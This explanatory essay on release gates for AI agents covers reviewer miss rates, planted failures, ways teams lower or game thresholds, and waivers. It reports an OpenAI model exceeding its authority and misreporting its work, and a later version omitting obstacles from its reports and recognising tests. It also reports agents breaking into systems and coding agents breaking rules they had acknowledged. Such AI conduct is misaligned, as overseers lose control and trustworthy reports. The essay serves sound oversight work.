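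Suppose two reviewers each miss 60% of bad versions and either can stop a release. If their errors are independent, 36% of bad versions get past both. If the second reviewer in the cost example works at the same time as the first and adds $1,000 of staff time, the range in which review is cheapest widens from about 1.3–2.4% to about 0.9–3.7%. The improvement is smaller if both reviewers rely on the same misleading summary, and two reviewers will also stop more sound versions than one.

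None of these experiments compared reviewers from the shipping team with outsiders, so the argument for independent reviewers is mainly about incentives. Airbnb's process involves the teams whose metrics a change would harm, and those teams have a reason to look for problems. For the refund agent, someone from finance could review payments and someone from customer support could review answers, if they know the policy well enough to recognise a breach.

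### Measuring the miss rate with known failures

A team can test its reviewers directly by mixing versions it knows are bad with the real ones, much as Hossain and colleagues mixed violations with legitimate requests. To make a bad version, it could disable the refund agent's policy check or bring back a fault that once reached customers. The reviewers should know that some versions are planted, but not which ones. The software must prevent any planted version from shipping, even if a reviewer approves it.

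About 20 planted bad versions are enough to distinguish good review from poor review. A reviewer who misses 20% of bad versions would miss eight or more of the 20 only about 3% of the time, while one who misses 60% would miss seven or fewer only about 2% of the time. The estimate of the miss rate would still be imprecise. If reviewers miss four of the 20, the 95% interval for their true miss rate runs from about 6% to 44%. At $1,000 of staff time per version, the exercise would cost $20,000. A small team might instead plant individual bad answers among the transcripts, though this would measure how often reviewers miss a bad answer rather than how often they approve a bad version.

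The planted failures should vary in type and difficulty, since reviewers who always catch a disabled policy check may still miss a gradual decline in answer quality. Planting should also continue at a low rate after the first 20 failures, because a miss rate measured in a quiet month may not hold when the queue doubles.

### When nobody decides in time

The rule that the old version keeps running when a review deadline passes matters most when reviewers are busy. If a missed deadline counted as approval, more versions would go out unread whenever the reviewers' workload grew, which is also when they would be most likely to miss something.

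Hossain and colleagues tested a related rule for single actions. Their software blocked an agent's action if it detected a violation or lacked the evidence to decide. For one agent, this cut the share of violations that went ahead from 43.3% to 5.0% and interfered only slightly with legitimate tasks. The test didn't measure the effect of blocking on missing evidence separately from the effect of detecting violations, and it didn't involve reviewers who ran out of time. But the same reasoning applies to those reviewers, because an unanswered request for review provides no evidence that a version is safe.

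## Whether a threshold holds when there is pressure to ship

Keeping the old refund agent running is safe, but it disappoints anyone who has promised customers the new one. Suppose the first draft of the new version, with its six unauthorised refunds in 200 cases, falls below a 99% floor the day before launch. If the product manager can lower the floor that afternoon, the metric is soft in practice. It is also worse than an ordinary soft metric, because the product manager wants to ship and may leave no record of the approval.

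### Five ways around a floor

| What the team does | What happens at the gate |
|---|---|
| Grants a waiver | The score is still 97%, and the version ships anyway |
| Lowers the floor from 99% to 97% | 194 of 200 just passes |
| Changes the metric from hard to soft | The six refunds go to a reviewer among 44 failed checks |
| Drops five of the six failed cases as unrealistic | 194 of 195, or 99.5%, passes |
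| Patches the agent for exactly those six situations | 200 of 200 passes |

The first four don't change the agent. A waiver at least records the 97% and the name of whoever granted it, whereas lowering the floor or shortening the test produces a report that shows the version as passing.

Some test cases should be removed, like Monte Carlo's faulty tests. But if a team looks for faults only among the failed cases, every removal will raise the score. Some of the 194 passed cases may be faulty too, for example because the answer key wrongly lists a refund as authorised. The team should check passed and failed cases with equal care, or ask someone who doesn't know the results to decide which cases are valid.

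Tuning to the test is harder to spot because nobody changes the threshold, and it can happen unintentionally. Suppose a release can make at most two unauthorised refunds in 200 test cases. A version that makes them 3% of the time has about a 6% chance of passing. If the team submits ten such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%. Liang recommends rotating holdout sets, which are test cases that developers don't see and that change over time. If the team picks one passing version and it must then meet the same limit on 200 new hidden cases, the chance of a bad version getting through falls to about 3%.

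### Why a new threshold needs as much care as a new model

In the same June 2026 paper, Liang warns that "changing a gate can be as consequential as changing a model". Lowering the refund agent's floor from 99% to 97% raises the number of unauthorised refunds the company will accept each day from 100 to 300. A new language model that tripled the number would have to pass the gate, but lowering the floor may take only one edited line in a settings file, and the lower floor applies to every later version too.

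Liang would therefore keep thresholds under version control, alongside the prompts and code, and require a justification for every change. Each requirement has an owner, a threshold and a review date. In high-risk settings, the release report also lists the version of the test data, the comparison with the baseline, the statistical method, known blind spots and any waivers. An auditor could see from that report that the refund test had five fewer cases than at the last release.

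Liang has not yet tested whether teams that follow this proposal ship fewer defects. Following it also takes time from the people who must agree on the criteria and maintain the tests.

OpenAI keeps a public record of some changes to its tests. The change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model it released on 3 September, has a 22 September entry on updates to some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model respects its instructions and limits. OpenAI added the model's results on the updated tests to an appendix, which gives later models a fair baseline. The entry doesn't include the reason for the updates, which a release team should record in its own log.

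A threshold can also turn out to be wrong. The refund team might learn that customers don't mind a fault it had treated as serious. The safest rule is to apply a new threshold only from the next version, so the version that prompted the change stays blocked. The team should make an exception only if the check is faulty, for example if it flagged a refund that the policy allows. Someone outside the product team can confirm the error from the payment log, and correcting the count leaves the threshold unchanged.

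That outsider should also be the only person who can edit the thresholds. If the product manager can edit them too, a rule against lowering them is easy to forget on launch day.

### Why waivers should expire

Banning waivers would sometimes keep a worse agent running. Suppose a supplier's update causes the live refund agent to make ten unauthorised refunds in every 200 cases, and the replacement makes six. Blocking the replacement would lead to another 200 unauthorised refunds a day. The best response is to turn off payments in both versions, but if the company can't do that, a waiver is reasonable. A ban would also tempt people to get around a floor in other ways, which are harder to trace.

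Liang's gate records the remaining risk with each waiver. The waiver should also have an expiry date and cover only one version. If no corrected version has passed by that date, the software should withdraw the agent's permission to pay refunds. Without an expiry date, next week's version will probably get the same waiver because the previous one did, and the floor will have become 97% without anyone deciding to change it.

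The approver should be someone who would bear the consequences of a breach. For the refund agent, the finance director is a better choice than the product manager, whose bonus may depend on the launch date. The company should also count its waivers. Airbnb's reviewers stop about a fifth of the launches that its soft guardrails flag. If managers waive a hard metric nine times out of ten, only a tenth of the releases that fail it are blocked, so it is less strict in practice than Airbnb's soft guardrails.

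### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to GPT-6 Astra. The update had become better at finishing tasks but worse at respecting limits. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September.

OpenAI's fullest statements came from Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. According to NDTV Profit, Jain said the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. But *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also fell short in how it told users what work it had done.

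Press accounts of the Journal's report go beyond those quotations and describe more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, including inaccurate accounts of what the new model had done. Digital Trends adds that the model could proceed without asking the user's permission and sometimes used external tools even when that could be unsafe.

The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had set a demanding baseline. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was therefore better at staying within its authority, and OpenAI refused to give up that improvement for more persistence.

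A floor would have required that refusal, but the refusal doesn't show that OpenAI used one. Neither its statements nor the press accounts give a numerical threshold or a score. An automatic rule may have blocked the model, or managers may have reviewed a soft failure and decided against release. Jain's remark that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off" fits the second explanation slightly better.

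The two qualities also conflict. An agent that works around obstacles will sometimes work around a deliberate one, such as a missing permission. Jain told the Journal that the right balance is hard to find. If a team rewards its agent for finishing more tasks, it should expect the agent to exceed its authority more often, and it should set that floor before training begins.

OpenAI was under commercial pressure to release the model. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, describes the company as scrambling to gain ground on Anthropic among business customers. But it was also under unusual pressure to be careful. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and a week before the cancellation it had acknowledged that they had targeted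 two US government websites. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been very embarrassing that month. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do at a quieter time. In April 2025, it had released a sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

### The version that did ship

OpenAI kept the same base model for later versions, and Jain said it would look for the cause of the problems and train the model to behave correctly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after news of the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

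Its safety results were mixed. In system card passages quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and easier to trick into breaking its rules. OpenAI responded to the second problem by adjusting what the model refuses. It said it was investigating the causes of the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

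OpenAI released a model that reported its work less fully than the last public version, seven weeks after cancelling another partly because of how it reported its work. The omissions may have been much rarer than the failures in GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may consider it less serious to leave out an obstacle than to misreport an action. It may also have lowered its threshold. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know what the threshold was. They can tell that OpenAI did not treat every decline in honest reporting as a reason to block a release. If it had published a threshold before testing either model, anyone could check whether it had applied the same one to both.

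Zvi objects that even an equal score means OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in use, much as it would if the model had been tuned to the test. But the quoted results don't show how large that effect is, so they give more reason to doubt the comparison than to conclude that the model got worse.

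### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic loosened a commitment by revising a published policy, rather than on a release day. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it develops potentially dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

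The argument for such a change is that a pause by one company doesn't stop the others. If a careful developer pauses and a less careful one overtakes it, the most capable model may end up with weaker safeguards than if nobody had paused. Keeping the pledge could then make the world less safe.

The obvious objection is that the new policy's exception lets a company continue in a close race, when it has the most reason to cut corners and the pledge is most needed. The company also judges its own lead and has an interest in the result. Because the threshold depends on what competitors are doing, it can stop applying without anyone breaking a rule.

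The argument for the change may hold for frontier model development, but it doesn't apply to most agents. An unauthorised refund costs the retailer the same whether or not a rival has launched a refund agent. A release team that cites competition to justify a waiver is usually describing lost sales, which its floor already excludes as a reason to release.

### Releasing a version without its most dangerous features

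When GPT-6 Astra crossed a danger threshold, OpenAI neither blocked it nor released all of it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first to do so. A model reaches that level if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
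- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Under OpenAI's rules, reaching this level requires stronger safeguards but doesn't prohibit release. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened those safeguards. It released the model on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and soon after to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber features. Anthropic had already restricted its Mythos model in a similar way, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

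The restriction depends on the model and the software around it refusing everyone else. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to detect misuse. It acknowledged that these checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

OpenAI tightened the restrictions again with GPT-6.2 to contain a growing danger. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that OpenAI set stricter default limits even though they made the new model less useful than the old one for permitted security work.

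A restricted release works only if the company can separate the dangerous feature from the rest. OpenAI can withhold advanced cyber help from most users, but it couldn't have switched off a feature to stop GPT-6.1 Astra from exceeding its authority, because an agent can overstep in any task that gives it access to tools.

The refund team is in a better position because it can release its draft agent without letting it make payments. The agent could still track parcels and answer questions while staff handled refunds. The payment system has to enforce the restriction, since an instruction not to pay could fail just as the refund policy did. Managers will soon want to restore the agent's permission to pay, so the team should treat that change as a new release and require the agent to meet the floor first.

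It also helps to test before anyone has promised a launch date. OpenAI added alignment evaluations that can block an Astra model before staff use it widely as a coding agent. A threshold is easier to enforce at that stage because a failure delays colleagues rather than customers.

### When a gate isn't worth keeping

A threshold can also hold for too long. In *The Tax on the Happy Path*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes removing a gate he had built for the AI agents that write code for his project, Zabriskie. He built it because the agents would read a rule, acknowledge it and then break it. The gate required every change to have a permit stating which files the change could touch and how risky it was. Riskier changes also needed a proof file showing that the tests had passed.

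At first, the gate had nine faults, including ways around it and deadlocks, and he patched each one. By April 2026 it worked as designed, but he couldn't name anything it had caught. He checked the last 100 runs, which covered about a week, and found four failures. In all four, an ordinary test had failed both in the gate and in a separate check outside it. The checks that only the gate ran, on declared files and risk level, had blocked nothing.

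Whenever the shared code changed, the proof expired and the agent had to rerun all the tests, sometimes five or six times for one change in a busy week. Passing the check therefore took more effort as the amount of work grew, but still brought no benefit.

Meiklejohn concludes that a gate should catch failures that other checks miss, and that passing it should be less trouble than the failures it prevents. A gate that doesn't meet these conditions can weaken the useful gates. If most blocks are pointless, people learn to treat every block as something to get past, and they will treat the refund floor the same way.

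However, 100 runs are too few to show that a gate is useless. By the formula for clean runs, the gate could still be the only check that catches a fault in up to 3% of changes. The agents may also have stayed within their declared files because the gate was checking. Meiklejohn could find out by watching for violations now that the gate is gone.

When harms are rare and serious, a clean record is even weaker evidence that a gate is unnecessary. Suppose a gate costs $1,000 per release and a bad version does $1,000,000 of harm. The gate pays for itself if, once in 1,000 releases, it catches a bad version that every other check would miss. Ruling out that rate would take about 3,000 releases without such a catch, or more than 57 years of weekly releases. The team can find out sooner by planting known failures and seeing whether the other checks stop them. If those checks stop every kind of failure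 the gate is meant to catch, the team can remove the gate with much more confidence.

Meiklejohn decided to look at the numbers while regenerating a proof file for the fourth time, when anyone would most want the gate gone. He counted what it had caught before removing it, recorded the change and kept the old permits for later study. But he admits he had the information weeks earlier and has no way to catch the same mistake sooner next time. The review dates in Liang's register would help, because they let the owner of a threshold check what it has caught, how much trouble it has caused and how often people have waived it, all while no release is waiting.
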